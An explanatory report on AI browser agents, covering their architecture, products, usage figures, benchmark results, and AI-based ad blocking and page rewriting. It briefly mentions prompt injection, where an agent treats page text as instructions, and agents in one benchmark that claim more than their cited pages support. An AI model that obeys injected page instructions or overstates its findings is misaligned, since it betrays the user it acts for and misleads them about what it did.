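# AI browser agents and who controls what users see and do on the web

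## What a browser does, and what an AI agent adds to it

A web browser is a program that fetches pages from websites and displays them on the user's screen. An agentic browser adds an AI system, the agent, that can navigate, click, type and complete tasks for the user, such as comparing prices across several shops or filling in a long form. The agent may run in the user's own browser or in a browser on a company's servers. The company that supplies the agent, the agent vendor, usually also runs the AI model behind it. Most consumer products of this kind date from 2025 or later, and by late 2026 Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity all offered one.

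The web developed around people looking at pages. Site operators, the people and companies that run websites, design for these viewers, and advertisers pay to reach them. An agent adds another reader between the viewer and the page. Understanding what that changes requires knowing what happens when a page loads normally.

### From request to screen

When a user types in the address of a newspaper article, the browser looks up which machine on the internet hosts the site, opens a connection to it (nearly always encrypted) and sends a request in HTTP, the protocol that browsers and web servers share. The request names the page and includes a few details about the browser, along with any data the site stored in the browser on an earlier visit. The server, which is the site operator's computer, sends back an HTML file containing text with markup for the headings, links and buttons.

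That file usually refers to others, including images, style sheets that set fonts and layout, and scripts, which are small programs that run inside the browser. The browser requests each one separately, often from other companies' servers. It builds the document object model, or DOM, from the HTML. The DOM is a structured copy of the page in which an article contains its paragraphs and a form contains its fields. Software can read and change the DOM while the page is open, which is how a menu unfolds or a new comment appears without a reload. The browser then works out where each element goes and draws the page on the screen.

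The website's operator decides what the server sends, which can be the full article, the first paragraph, a login form or an error, and can differ between visitors. Once the reply arrives, the browser holds a copy, and what appears depends on the browser and its settings. The user can enlarge the type, translate the text or open a reader mode that shows only the article, and an ad blocker stops the browser from sending some requests. User-side control is the power to decide how to show, filter or use a page after the server has sent it.

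This power is limited to what the server sends. If a newspaper's server sends the whole article and a script then covers it with a subscription notice, software in the browser can remove the notice, but if the server sends only the opening paragraph, no browser can display the rest. The operator also keeps some influence after delivery, because the page's scripts run in the user's browser and can send back data about what happens there.

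A browser often holds pages from many operators at once, some of them possibly malicious, so it has to keep the pages apart. It separates them by origin, which is the combination of protocol, host name and port (a number that identifies one service on a machine). Two articles in the same newspaper normally share an origin, while the user's bank has a different one. The same-origin policy stops code from one origin reading another origin's data, so a script on a recipe page cannot read the webmail open in the next tab.

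Each HTTP request is independent of earlier ones, so a site needs a way to recognize a user who has logged in. Once the user has entered the right password, the server sends a session cookie, a small piece of data that the browser stores and returns with each later request to that site. The server ordinarily treats any request with a valid session cookie as coming from the account holder, whether a person or a program clicked the button.

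Advertising pays for many free web pages. The operator leaves slots in the page, and as the page loads, the browser contacts an advertising company, whose servers pick an advertisement for each slot, often through an auction that takes a fraction of a second. Each showing of an advertisement is called an ad impression, and sellers usually quote prices per thousand impressions (CPM). At a CPM of $4, a page with five advertisements earns two cents per visit before any middleman takes a share. Other advertisers pay only for a click or a sale. In each case, payment depends on what happens after the page leaves the server, and advertisers pay on the assumption that a person is looking at the page.

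### The browser as the user's agent

Web engineers have long called the browser a "user agent", and they mean it fairly literally. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) develops many of the web's technical standards, and its Technical Architecture Group advises on their design. The group's *Web Platform Design Principles* (2026) ranks what should take priority in a trade-off: users' needs first, then those of page authors, browser makers and specification writers, in that order, with theoretical purity last. The group concedes that the order is not absolute, partly because users get less from a web that is hard to write for. The ranking is advice to people who design standards, and it does not oblige a site operator to send anything.

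On 22 October 2026 the same group set out a browser's duties to its user in W3C's *User Agents* (2026). The document defines a user agent as any software that interacts with outside websites on a user's behalf, including search engines, voice assistants and generative AI systems that summarise pages or perform actions on them. It assigns all of them duties of protection, honesty and loyalty. Protection means that visiting a page should be safe. Honesty includes giving users "meaningful visibility" into the software's sources, actions and results when it transforms content or acts where they cannot easily watch. Loyalty means putting the user's interests above those of every other party, including the company that made the software. Neither the W3C nor its members have endorsed the document, so these duties are browser engineers' considered view of what is right and are not enforced.

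Browser makers have compromised under this principle before. Around 2012, they feared that copyright owners would keep films and music off the web, so they agreed to build in a copy-protection system, Encrypted Media Extensions. A browser with that system will play a film but will not help the user copy it. The W3C group considers this a compromise made for users' benefit that restricts only the media they choose to play, but acknowledges that many people think it was a mistake. Individual users had no part in those negotiations, and they are unlikely to have one when agent vendors and large sites negotiate terms.

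In the ranking, an AI agent's vendor comes third, as the maker of a user agent, behind the user and the author of the page. Vendors may or may not follow this order in practice.

### Assistants, agents and crawlers

Reports about "AI traffic" often group together programs that do different jobs, such as assistants and agents. An assistant reads a page that the user has open and produces text about it, such as a summary or an answer to a question, without changing anything on the site. An agent also acts by following links, typing into fields and pressing buttons, and its actions can have consequences outside the browser, such as an order or a booking.

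Gemini in Chrome, Google's AI system inside its own browser, can both summarise pages and carry out tasks of several steps. Summaries are available to any user who has Gemini in Chrome, while "auto browse", the feature that carries out tasks, is for subscribers, as Sood reported in *Android users just got one of Chrome's biggest Gemini upgrades* (2026). Jacob Bank, a vice-president of product at Google, used auto browse to complete a school lottery form of more than ten pages for his daughter, according to *Chrome's auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier* (McNeal, 2026).

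Agents also differ in how they connect to a browser. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026), a paper on the security of agentic browsing, distinguishes native agentic browsers such as Perplexity's Comet, which have a built-in agent, from tools such as Browser Use that control an ordinary browser from outside.

A crawler collects pages in bulk for a company, to build a search index or train a model, with no particular user waiting for the result. OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon each run separate bots for training, for search, and for fetching a page when somebody asks a chatbot a question (Pogorelec, 2026, *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta*). The fetching bot is a borderline case, because a user prompts the visit but the bot only retrieves the page. Each bot has its own name, so a site operator can allow or refuse it by name, for instance in robots.txt, the file in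 which sites publish their rules for automated visitors. Rules based on names don't affect an agent that uses a regular browser and none of those names. At a meeting in London in March 2026, the W3C's architecture group discussed this problem and how the web should tell humans, bots and users' agents apart, according to API Evangelist.

Most of what DataDome, a company that sells bot detection, calls "AI agent traffic" is crawling. The company counted nearly 25 billion requests of this kind in the third quarter of 2026, as Pogorelec reports. Two Meta bots that gather pages in bulk made about half of them. Agentic browsers made 58.2 million requests in September, roughly 0.2% of the quarterly total. The 25 billion figure therefore doesn't measure how much people use agents to shop.

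### Products and usage since 2025

Perplexity, an AI search company, released Comet on 9 July 2025, at first only to subscribers on its most expensive plan, and made it free that October. On 21 October 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT Atlas, a browser for Mac computers with an assistant in a sidebar and an "agent mode" for paying users. OpenAI closed Atlas on 9 August 2026 and merged it with ChatGPT and Codex, its programming agent, into a single desktop application.

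Google added its agent, auto browse, to its existing browser, Chrome, which accounts for about 69% of browser use worldwide. Google's research lab had begun testing a web agent, Project Mariner, in December 2024. Auto browse arrived in Chrome in early 2026 for subscribers to the two most expensive plans. It reached Android in May, according to McNeal, and Sood describes a rollout to phones across the US in August. On 3 December 2026, Google extended it to the cheaper AI Plus plan, but only in the US and India.

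Meta's Muse, which opened to adults in the US on 8 September 2026, departs furthest from the familiar browser. The user messages it in its own app or in WhatsApp, and Muse can open a browser and fill in forms, according to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). Meta's *Introducing Muse* describes this browser as running on a dedicated virtual machine, in effect a private computer in a data centre. Meta says the agent keeps working there after the user closes the app and checks with them before it sends an email or buys anything. A user can therefore buy something without loading the shop's page on their own device.

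Muse overtook its rivals within weeks. *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (Rijo, 2026) reports that HUMAN Security, which protects websites against bots, attributed 59% of the agent requests it saw in October 2026 to Muse and about 30% to three OpenAI products. Comet's share had fallen to 3.6%. Total agent traffic on those sites was 2.6 times its September level and about eight times its August level. Meta told investors in October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up a Muse agent and about a quarter of them used it on any given day.

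The growth starts from a very small base. *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)* (Packer, 2026) examined 9.8 million visitors over 30 days and classed 0.2% of them as agents acting for a person. Bots made up another 44%, and excluding them, agents were about one in 300 visitors. The sample comes from a two-month-old detection service with a few dozen customers, and it leans towards sites that already suspected a bot problem. Still, Packer sells agent detection and had good reason to prefer a higher figure. The true share may also be somewhat higher, because detectors can miss agents that behave enough like people.

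It is harder to tell what agents do on their visits. Rijo reports that 85% of the requests HUMAN recorded went to product and search pages and 1.9% to a checkout. Packer cites figures from Microsoft's analytics service Clarity showing that a quarter of agent sessions reached a checkout. Both can be right, because one session sends many requests and only a few of them go to the checkout. However, Clarity's data also stops on 9 September, the day after Muse appeared. People also use agents for more than shopping. In EMARKETER's breakdown of what Comet users asked its agent to do, productivity, learning and research made up 57% of queries and shopping 10%.

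These numbers are small, but agents are already changing who reads a page first. A person using an ordinary browser can restyle or trim a page but still looks at it, and the site's operator can count on that. With an agent, software reads the page first, and the user may see only a summary or a receipt. Operators have begun to resist, and Amazon has sued Perplexity over Comet's visits to its shop. Pages can also influence the agent through prompt injection, which is text or images that the agent wrongly treats as instructions. The vendor trains the model, sets its defaults and, in Muse's case, runs the computer that hosts the browser. This leaves open whether the control that site operators lose goes to the user or to the company that made the agent.

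## How an agent reads a page and acts on it

An agent works through a web task by repeatedly looking at the page, picking an action and carrying it out. The AI model only picks the actions. A program around the model, which developers call the harness, captures the page, sends it to the model and operates the browser.

### The loop

The user starts with a request in ordinary language, such as "order wireless earbuds for no more than $50". The harness sends the model this request along with the vendor's standing instructions and a description of the current page. It also sends earlier observations and actions from the same task (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *SPIDES*), which are the model's only record of what it has done so far.

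In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), a text-based agent receives the user's request, its own last action, any error message, the page's address and a list of the visible elements it can click. The harness caps the accumulated text at 26,000 tokens (word fragments). When a task exceeds the cap, the harness drops the oldest rounds and keeps a short summary of facts, so the agent can lose a delivery charge it read early on if the summary leaves it out.

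The model replies with an action from a fixed set, such as click, type, scroll or navigate, and the details needed to perform it, like the target of a click or the address to navigate to. The harness performs the action in the browser and then captures the page again, because the action's effect can't be known beforehand. Zverev and colleagues point out that the same click command may follow a link or delete an account.

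The loop ends when the model judges the task complete or needs the user, for instance to enter a password. Researchers usually add a limit, such as 100 steps in *Odysseys* (2026). Agents can also stop too early. *WebArena-Pro* (2026) gave web tasks to five coding agents, including one to publish a page titled "my summer vacation". Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly concluded that the page didn't exist and stopped, while the other agents found and published it. Each agent averaged between 28 and 37 tool calls (commands from the model to its software) per task.

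### Three ways to read a page

A harness can show the model a page as a screenshot, the DOM or the accessibility tree, a simplified description of the page's text and controls made for screen readers. *TimeWarp* (2026) shows one wiki home page in all three forms. In the screenshot, the link to the home page is a word in a row of links. In the HTML, it is wrapped in tags and attributes. In the accessibility tree, it is a single line that gives its type (link), name (Home) and number (8) and marks it as clickable.

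Screenshots work on almost anything with a display. *OS-Omni* (2026) uses them for its main results because many applications do not supply clean structured data. A screenshot captures layout, colour, photographs and charts, and it shows when a pop-up covers a button. It leaves out anything below the visible part of the page, so the agent has to scroll and take another screenshot, which adds rounds. The model must also work out where to click on the image, and a small error can hit the wrong control.

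The DOM contains exact text, link addresses and off-screen or hidden elements, but it conveys little about what a photograph or a chart drawn as an image looks like. Its main drawback is length. Raw HTML makes each step slow and expensive, according to *Revisiting Observation Reduction for Web Agents* (2026), so harnesses often strip out scripts and other parts that seem irrelevant.

The accessibility tree is much shorter than the DOM. In an example from Zverev and colleagues, the heading of a shop page becomes one line with the product's name, its price and the reference "e1", which the model can use to refer to that element. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) notes that the tree, like the DOM, can include a button further down the page. The tree loses most of the visual layout, and a control the site's developer didn't label may appear without a useful name.

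The best form depends on the model and the task. In *Read More, Think More* (2026), stronger models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 did better with HTML than with the accessibility tree, while weaker open models often did worse. The two versions also differed in formatting, which may account for part of the gap. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (Gill, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on researching a subject and producing a document, spreadsheet or slide deck. Adding screenshots to the accessibility tree raised the share of checks passed from 13.6% to 39.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and from 38.0% to 46.7% for GPT-5.5. Slide layout is unusually visual, so screenshots would probably help less with an ordinary purchase.

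An agent that reads the DOM or the accessibility tree may read text that the user cannot see on screen, and one that relies on a screenshot may miss a condition further down the page.

### What the shop receives during a purchase

Suppose the user is logged in to a shop and asks an agent in their own browser to order wireless earbuds for no more than $50 including delivery. A typical run would look like this:

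| What the agent does | What the shop's server receives |
|---|---|
| Takes the user's request | Nothing; the request goes to the agent vendor |
| Opens the shop's home page | A request for the page with the user's network address, the browser's name and the session cookie, then requests for images and scripts |
| Captures the page for the model | Nothing from the capture itself |
| Types "wireless earbuds" and presses Enter | The search term, and often the half-typed words too, if the shop suggests searches |
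| Sets the price filter to $50 | A request for results under $50 |
| Opens three products | One request for each product page, plus its images |
| Puts one pair in the basket | The product's number and the quantity |
| Opens the checkout and reads the total | A request for the checkout page, to which the server replies with delivery, tax and the total |
| Compares the total with the limit | Nothing |
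| Presses the order button | A request to place the order with the chosen address and payment method |

The shop never receives the instruction. It can guess the price limit if the agent uses a price filter, but it learns less if the agent reads unfiltered results and discards the expensive ones. The limit exists only in the model's context. If the earbuds cost $46 and delivery costs $6, the agent has to notice that the total is over $50, because the shop will accept the order either way.

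The effect of a click or keystroke depends on the page, since the same position on the screen can be a picture on one page and an order button on the next. *CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) notes that any action that affects the site ends as an HTTP request with a definite meaning, such as adding an item or placing an order. A person's clicks would produce the same requests. The page's scripts may also report mouse movements and timing, which sites can use to detect agents.

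### The user's browser or the vendor's

An agent is called "local" when its browser runs on the user's laptop, but the model nearly always runs on a server, as Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* explains. Most of what the harness captures therefore goes to the model's provider.

If the agent's browser runs on the user's own computer, an online shop sees the user's home or office network address. If the browser runs in a data centre, as it does with Meta's Muse, the shop sees an address belonging to the vendor or its hosting company, possibly in another region. The shop may then quote delivery to the wrong place or ask for an extra login check.

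A local agent can also use the logins already stored in the browser. A vendor can instead give the agent a separate profile with no cookies or passwords, but then the agent cannot buy anything from the user's account until someone logs in. A browser on the vendor's servers normally starts logged out. Once the user signs in there, the session cookie is stored on a machine the vendor controls.

With a local browser, the whole page reaches the user's device, and the harness sends some or all of it to the vendor. With a remote browser, the whole page reaches the vendor's machine first, and the user sees whatever the vendor's app displays, which may be a live view or only a message that an order has gone through. Either way, the vendor can learn a lot about what the user reads and buys, and the vendor's policies determine what happens to that data.

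### How Comet works

Perplexity's Comet is a well-documented example of the local kind, because security researchers have analysed it and Amazon's lawsuit put its design before a court. In a brief supporting Perplexity, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital rights group, joined by Mozilla and three other organisations, described Comet as an ordinary browser on the user's computer, an assistant inside that browser, and AI systems on Perplexity's servers. Only the browser contacts Amazon, and it keeps the session cookie and the user's password on the device.

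The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that heard the case, gave a similar account. In the passage quoted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a site that follows AI lawsuits, the assistant "takes screenshots of the browser view", sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on how to navigate Amazon's site. The brief came from Perplexity's side, but the judges found its description consistent with what both companies had told them, according to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026). This division of labour later mattered legally because the court had to decide who was accessing Amazon's computers.

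Zenity Labs' *Perplexity Comet*, a security study of the browser's code, describes how the browser carries out a request. The user types the request into a side panel, which sends it to the model on Perplexity's servers. The model's answer streams back to the panel over one connection. When the model needs to act, the panel passes the task to a browser extension, which opens a second connection to the servers for commands and results. These commands can open an address, fill in a form or run a batch of clicks and keystrokes at given pixel positions.

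They can also ask for the page's contents. The extension then gets the full accessibility tree from the browser and returns it as text, with a reference for each element the agent can click or fill in, so "click on submit" becomes "click on ref_32". Another command converts the page's text into a plain document. The court's description therefore covers only one of the ways Comet reads a page. According to the brief, "limited information" about the page goes to Perplexity, but a full accessibility tree can contain most of the page's readable text, including past purchases on an order history page.

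The session cookie can stay on the user's computer while the agent works. Perplexity's servers only need to send the browser the address to open, and the browser attaches the cookie itself, as it would for a person. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) likewise places cookies and browsing data on the user's machine and the chat and agent sessions on Perplexity's servers. But the assistant can also read the browsing history, so keeping the cookie local does not keep the user's activity private from Perplexity.

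While the agent works, Comet tints the browser window and lists the agent's actions in the side panel, according to the AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agent products. But Amazon receives ordinary browser requests labelled as coming from Chrome. Users can block the agent from acting on sites they choose, and Zenity Labs found that Perplexity can also block sites. Perplexity updates Comet's extensions from its own servers, so it can change what the agent does on a user's computer without going through Google's extension store.

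### How often agents finish

Agents' success rates in 2026 run from 97% to below 3%, mostly because the tests use different tasks and grading methods. Steel.dev, which sells browser services for agents and tracks benchmark scores, lists 97.0% for Browser Use's cloud agent on Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks that involve finding information on live sites. The top score Steel.dev lists for Zhang, Wang and colleagues' *ClawBench* (2026) is 33.3%.

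Those tasks are closer to the earbuds example. Zhang and colleagues gave eight models 153 purchases, bookings, applications and similar tasks on 144 live sites. A person first completed each task so the team could identify the HTTP request that would finalise it. When an agent sent that request, the test software recorded it and blocked it from reaching the site. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest success rate, at an average of $7.51 in model fees per attempt. GLM-5, a cheaper model, completed 24.2% of the tasks at $0.64 per attempt. Dividing cost by success rate gives about $23 per completed task for Sonnet 4.6 and $2.60 for GLM-5, not counting the time users would spend finding out which tasks failed. Sonnet 4.6 also judged the results and could have favoured its own runs, but human reviewers passed slightly more of those runs than it did.

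Other tests include *ComboShoppingBench* (2026), in which agents must fill a basket within a budget using coupons, and *EverydayBench* (2026), which sets varied tasks on the live web and checks the agents' claims against the pages they cite. *CAP* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces tasks that mostly span several websites and require fiddly controls such as sliders and maps.

| Benchmark | Number and type of tasks | Best full success | Time or cost per task |
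|---|---|---|---|
| *ComboShoppingBench* | 291 baskets with budgets and coupons | 61.2% | – |
| *EverydayBench* | 77 everyday tasks on the live web | 54.55% | – |
| Zhang and colleagues | 153 purchases, bookings and forms | 33.3% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | $7.51; 30-minute limit |
| Xu and colleagues | 198 tasks, mostly across several sites | 8.0% (Manus); Comet 6.0% | Manus 5.3 minutes; Comet 6.5 |
| Gill and colleagues | 110 documents, spreadsheets and slide decks | 2.7% (Comet); ChatGPT Atlas 0% | Over two hours for a person, by estimate |

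The lowest scores are partly due to strict grading. A task in Gill and colleagues' test has about 25 checks, and the agent must pass them all. An agent with a 97% chance of passing each check, independent of the others, would complete only 47% of such tasks. Comet passed about 65% of the checks. The automatic graders also make mistakes. An expert who reviewed 100 of their verdicts agreed with 82. Even so, many of Comet's results were unusable, including a slide deck with a jumbled layout that passed more than half its checks.

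Xu and colleagues also gave their tasks to twelve computer science graduate students, who fully completed 10% of them and took 16.3 minutes on average. Comet was faster and earned 48% partial credit to the students' 35%, but it fully completed fewer tasks. The team tested the commercial products in late 2025, so these scores are about a year old.

Results depend on the harness as well as the model. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 39.1% of Gill and colleagues' checks in an open-source harness and 64.7% inside Comet. A model's score in one test may therefore be a poor predictor of how well a product using the same model performs.

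Newer models are faster and more accurate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of general computer use, and took roughly 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. These times come from simulations, but they suggest that long tasks are still better done in the background than while the user watches.

### Where agents still fail

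Six of the eight models in Zhang and colleagues' test often reached the final confirmation but did not press the button. Some of this may be caution that a user would welcome before a payment. A product that asked for approval at that point could turn some of these failures into completed orders.

Visual controls cause problems earlier in the task. In Xu and colleagues' test, the agents scored 0% at reading values from charts and 11% at choosing a range of dates, a routine step in booking travel. Google Flights was among the hardest sites, while Wikipedia, which is mostly plain text, was among the easier ones.

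The shopping agents in *ComboShoppingBench* struggled when several items shared a budget and when using one coupon ruled out another. In research tasks, the stronger agents in *EverydayBench* most often lost points for claiming more than the cited page supported, an error that a user who reads only the agent's summary would miss. In *WebArena-Pro*, GPT-6.1 Sol wrote all six files that a task required but left them on its own machine and didn't finish the job in the online drive.

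*Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) points out that a failed task on a live site can reflect the agent's limits, the site's restrictions, or both. Zhang and colleagues saw agents repeatedly retry checks meant to keep bots out, and Sonnet 4.6's failed runs used a median of 120 tool calls, compared with 64 for its successful ones. But blocking explains only part of the problem. Even when Xu and colleagues left out sites that block automated visitors or require a login, the best agent completed only 8% of the tasks.

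## Removing and rewriting page content for the user

Changing what a page shows is easier for software than buying something on it. People have done it since the mid-2000s with browser extensions, small programs that add functions to a browser. The best known are ad blockers. About 31.5% of internet users worldwide use one, according to *Privacy vs. Profit* (2025). Most ad blockers rely on lists that volunteers maintain by hand. Language models can do more because they can act on what a passage means as well as where it came from, but they are slower and sometimes damage the page.

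### Lists of addresses and page elements

A list-based ad blocker follows a filter list, which is a text file of rules. It checks the address of each request against the list before the browser sends it, and checks the elements of the page once it has loaded. *The Future of Ad Blocking* (Storey, Reisman and colleagues, 2017) gives examples from EasyList, the most prominent list. One rule cancels any request whose address contains ".com/doubleclick/" (DoubleClick is a Google advertising service). Another hides any part of a page that the site's developer labelled "Ad3Right". Cancelling a request saves data and can stop tracking scripts from loading, while hiding an element only removes it from view.

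Comparing text takes little computing power, so the main requirement is people's time. EasyList's volunteers made about 8,000 sets of changes in 2015, adding some 21,600 rules and removing about 10,000. Many rules stay on the list after they stop being useful. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, cite research finding that roughly 90% of the list's request-blocking rules did nothing during typical browsing, and that mistaken rules could stay in place for weeks or months. But the list is public, and anyone who disagrees with a rule can argue for a change or maintain a separate copy.

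A site can defeat a filter list by changing what its rules refer to. It can move its ads to a new address, or serve them from the same address as its articles, so that a rule broad enough to block the ads would also block the articles' photographs. It can also disguise the page's structure, as Facebook did in August 2016 when it gave newsfeed ads the same outer markup as ordinary posts. Adblock Plus, a popular blocker, had new rules within days, but Facebook changed the markup again, and the blocker still couldn't remove those ads when Storey and colleagues published their paper the following year.

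### User scripts

A user script is a short program that a user installs to run on a particular site after the page loads. It can change almost anything in the page's DOM, for instance by hiding a column of recommendations or sorting products by price per kilo. The script's author decides in advance what it will look for and what it will do. Running the script takes almost no computing power, but somebody has to write the code and repair it when the site's operator redesigns the page and breaks it, even unintentionally.

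Most people couldn't write their own scripts because they didn't know how to program, but language models have largely removed that obstacle. *Injectra* (2026), a paper on extending desktop applications built with web technology, describes the usual process. The user explains the change in ordinary words or points to something on the screen, the model writes the code, and the software runs it. No agent has to plan a series of steps. Once the script exists, it can run on every visit without calling the model again, which keeps costs low. Gamba and colleagues ask whether an ordinary user could have an agent build a whole ad-blocking browser from Chromium, the open-source software underneath Chrome. They expect platforms to try to block such tools and leave open who would win.

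### Recognising an advertisement by its appearance

Storey and colleagues argued that users could win the contest over ads with what they call perceptual ad blocking, in which a program looks for the same signs of an ad that a person would. Rules in the US and the European Union require ads to be recognisable as such, and much of the industry also marks them with a standard icon called AdChoices. They reasoned that the program should therefore find ads wherever they come from, and that a site could not hide these signs from the program without also hiding them from people.

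The team's prototype first finds parts of the page with the size and position of an ad. It then searches them for the word "Sponsored" or the AdChoices icon, using text recognition where the words are part of an image, and can check whether the label links to a page about advertising policy. In a test on Facebook, it identified all 50 ads. On a sample of news sites, it found 208 of 212 ads with the AdChoices icon and raised three false alarms. The AdChoices module needed only 28 lines of code on top of a shared library, because there are far fewer labelling standards than addresses that serve ads.

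The paper also considers sites that withhold their content when they detect an ad blocker. An extension has more power in the browser than the page's own scripts, so it can intercept a script's checks of the page and return the results it would get from an unaltered page. A prototype that did this blocked ads on 50 sites that tried to detect blockers, and none detected it. If a site disguises its detection script, the extension can look for that script and disable it, but the site cannot disable the extension. In *The future of ad blocking*, a blog post about the paper he co-wrote, Narayanan attributes this advantage to the architecture of browsers, though he does not claim that the blocker is undefeatable.

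The paper's own data showed one weakness, since 37 of the 173 ads the team examined on news sites had no label. The team expected that share to fall as the industry matured.

In *AdVersarial* (2018), Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues challenged the central assumption that a program can see what a person sees. Facebook was already disguising the markup of its "Sponsored" labels, so they reasoned that a robust blocker would have to judge the finished image of the page with a trained classifier. Such classifiers are known to give wrong answers when an attacker changes an image too slightly for a person to notice. The team altered ads, labels and ordinary content to fool seven ad detectors, and succeeded against all of them, with success rates of 100%. An altered ad still looks like an ad to a person, so it can satisfy the law and get past the blocker.

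They also thought the attacker had the easier job, because a publisher can download the blocker and test alterations at leisure until one works, while the blocker has to decide almost instantly on the user's computer. A third party could also cause harm, as in one demonstration where a Facebook user uploaded an altered image that made the blocker treat another person's post as an ad and hide it.

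These attacks depended on having a copy of the classifier. A large model on a vendor's server is harder to copy, but using one means sending images of the user's pages to the vendor. General models can also detect advertisements without special training, although not yet very precisely in the tests available. *XBIDetective* (2025), a study of why pages look different in different browsers, used a vision-language model (one that accepts images as well as text) to check screenshots for advertisements. The model detected 90% of the screenshots that contained them, but 30% of the screenshots it flagged had none. The test didn't include any attempts to fool the model. A blocker with that error rate would probably hide a good deal of ordinary content.

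### Filtering and reordering by meaning

A language model takes text and an instruction, such as "hide posts that insult people", and returns a score or a new version of the text, so it can filter content by qualities that have no fixed web address, markup or appearance. Most tests of this approach have used social media feeds.

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of people using X, formerly Twitter. The extension intercepted the feed and sent it to the team's server, which picked out political posts. A language model then counted how many of eight attitudes each post expressed, including hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices. In one experiment, the team moved posts with a count of four or more far down the feed. The process added about three seconds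 to the loading time when a participant first opened the feed.

The change lasted a week and cut exposure to hostile posts by 91% compared with a control group. Participants then rated the opposing party 2.1 points warmer on a 100-point scale. In a parallel experiment, the team moved hostile posts up instead, and ratings fell by 2.5 points. These effects are small, but 74% of all 1,256 participants, some of whom had unaltered feeds, said they noticed no effect on their experience. A company that ran such a filter could probably shift its users' views a little without their noticing.

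Other researchers have given users the choice. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes a tool by Kolluri and colleagues that lets people reorder their feeds by 78 values, including wisdom and usefulness. The extension in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) could also add posts to feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit. Of the 17,095 people who installed it in 2024, 9,386 kept it for at least a week. The team recruited them through survey and market research companies, so people who wanted such a tool might keep it at a different rate.

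All these extensions intercept the data that fills a feed on a platform's website. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) describes this method for other researchers. The extensions do not work in the platforms' phone apps, and a platform operator can break them by changing the data format.

Sponsored passages inside an article are harder to filter than separate ads. A filter list can remove a box loaded from an advertising server, but it has no rule for a paragraph that praises a mattress because the manufacturer paid for it. Chatbot answers that mix advertising with information pose the same problem, and researchers have begun to test filters for them. In *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) trained models to mark the exact words of ads in an answer. The models remained largely effective when the advertiser changed style, for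 example by making the pitch less explicit. The team also tested much simpler models, because an ad blocker has to run on ordinary phones and laptops.

*Advertising in AI systems* (2025) proposes having a second model rewrite the answer without the advertising. This takes one extra model call, but it works only if the second model recognises the ad. Another version, which takes more calls, repeats the original question with different cookies or locations so that different ads appear, and the second model keeps what the answers have in common. Both versions need a model that is itself free of advertising. A paid recommendation with no label may read exactly like sincere praise, in which case the model cannot identify it from the text alone.

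An assistant can also answer the user's question without displaying the page, so the user sees none of its ads or pop-ups. The user then can't easily tell what the answer left out, and sponsored text on the page may still have influenced the answer.

### Undoing manipulative design

Many sites use what researchers call deceptive or dark patterns, designs that push people towards choices they would not otherwise make. Examples include a countdown timer on an offer, a "reject" button that looks disabled, and a checkbox with confusing wording. Earlier tools tried to detect and highlight these patterns. *Don't Detect, Just Correct* (Schäfer, Preuschoff and colleagues, 2025) skips detection and has a language model rewrite the page.

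Researchers gave GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, the HTML of 26 pages they had designed and the instruction "Make that less manipulative". They then fed each result back to the model, ten times in all. The third version was the best on average. By then the model had removed the manipulation fully in 45% of cases and partly in another 24%, but it had broken the page or invented facts in 16%. For example, it changed a product's size from XXL to XL. Adding 12 rules to the first instruction raised full removal to 72%, with partial removal in another 19%, and cut serious errors to 3%. Only one of the researchers rated these later results, so the improvement is somewhat uncertain.

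Real websites proved much harder. *DPGuard* (vom Bruch, 2025), a bachelor's thesis from the same research group, turned the idea into a browser extension and tested it on ten real pages and ten of the prepared ones. The extension reduced the manipulation in about half the runs on prepared pages but in only 12.5% of the runs on real pages, and it never completely removed the manipulation from a real page. More than half the runs on real pages produced no result, often because the page was too long for the model. When the extension did return a result for a real page, the page still worked in 68% of cases. On *The Guardian*'s cookie banner, it removed a yellow highlight but left a heading that began "Rejection hurts".

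Vom Bruch's extension could also use a smaller model on the user's own computer, which keeps the page private. That model took nearly four times as long as GPT-4o, even on a PC with a high-end graphics card. It also made an honest newsletter form misleading by reversing the meaning of its checkbox, so people who left the box empty would think they had subscribed. Current models accept longer pages and would probably make fewer mistakes. But such an error can cost the user money, and a user who sees only the rewritten page is unlikely to catch it. The extension keeps the original page so the user can switch back.

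Rewriting a page also cannot remove some kinds of manipulation. Schäfer and colleagues left out designs such as compulsory registration and hard-to-cancel subscriptions, because changing the HTML on the user's screen does not change what the company's server requires.

### How site operators respond

Besides disguising their ads, operators try to detect blockers. A script can check whether a known advertising file has loaded, or place a fake ad on the page as bait and see whether it disappears. It can also measure the small delays a blocker causes. Estimates of how many sites do this vary with the method and the date. Gamba and colleagues cite 6–7% of high-traffic sites for one group of detection products, while Tramèr and colleagues cite 30% of the 10,000 most visited sites.

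An operator that detects an ad blocker can ask the user to turn it off, or put up a wall that refuses access until the user does. Gamba and colleagues describe field experiments on the *Forbes* website that compared strict walls with a softer approach that offered less intrusive ads. The walls reduced engagement, especially among less loyal readers, while the softer approach kept a broader audience and gradually persuaded some users to allow ads. A wall can therefore drive away more readers than it persuades to allow ads, at least where readers have alternatives.

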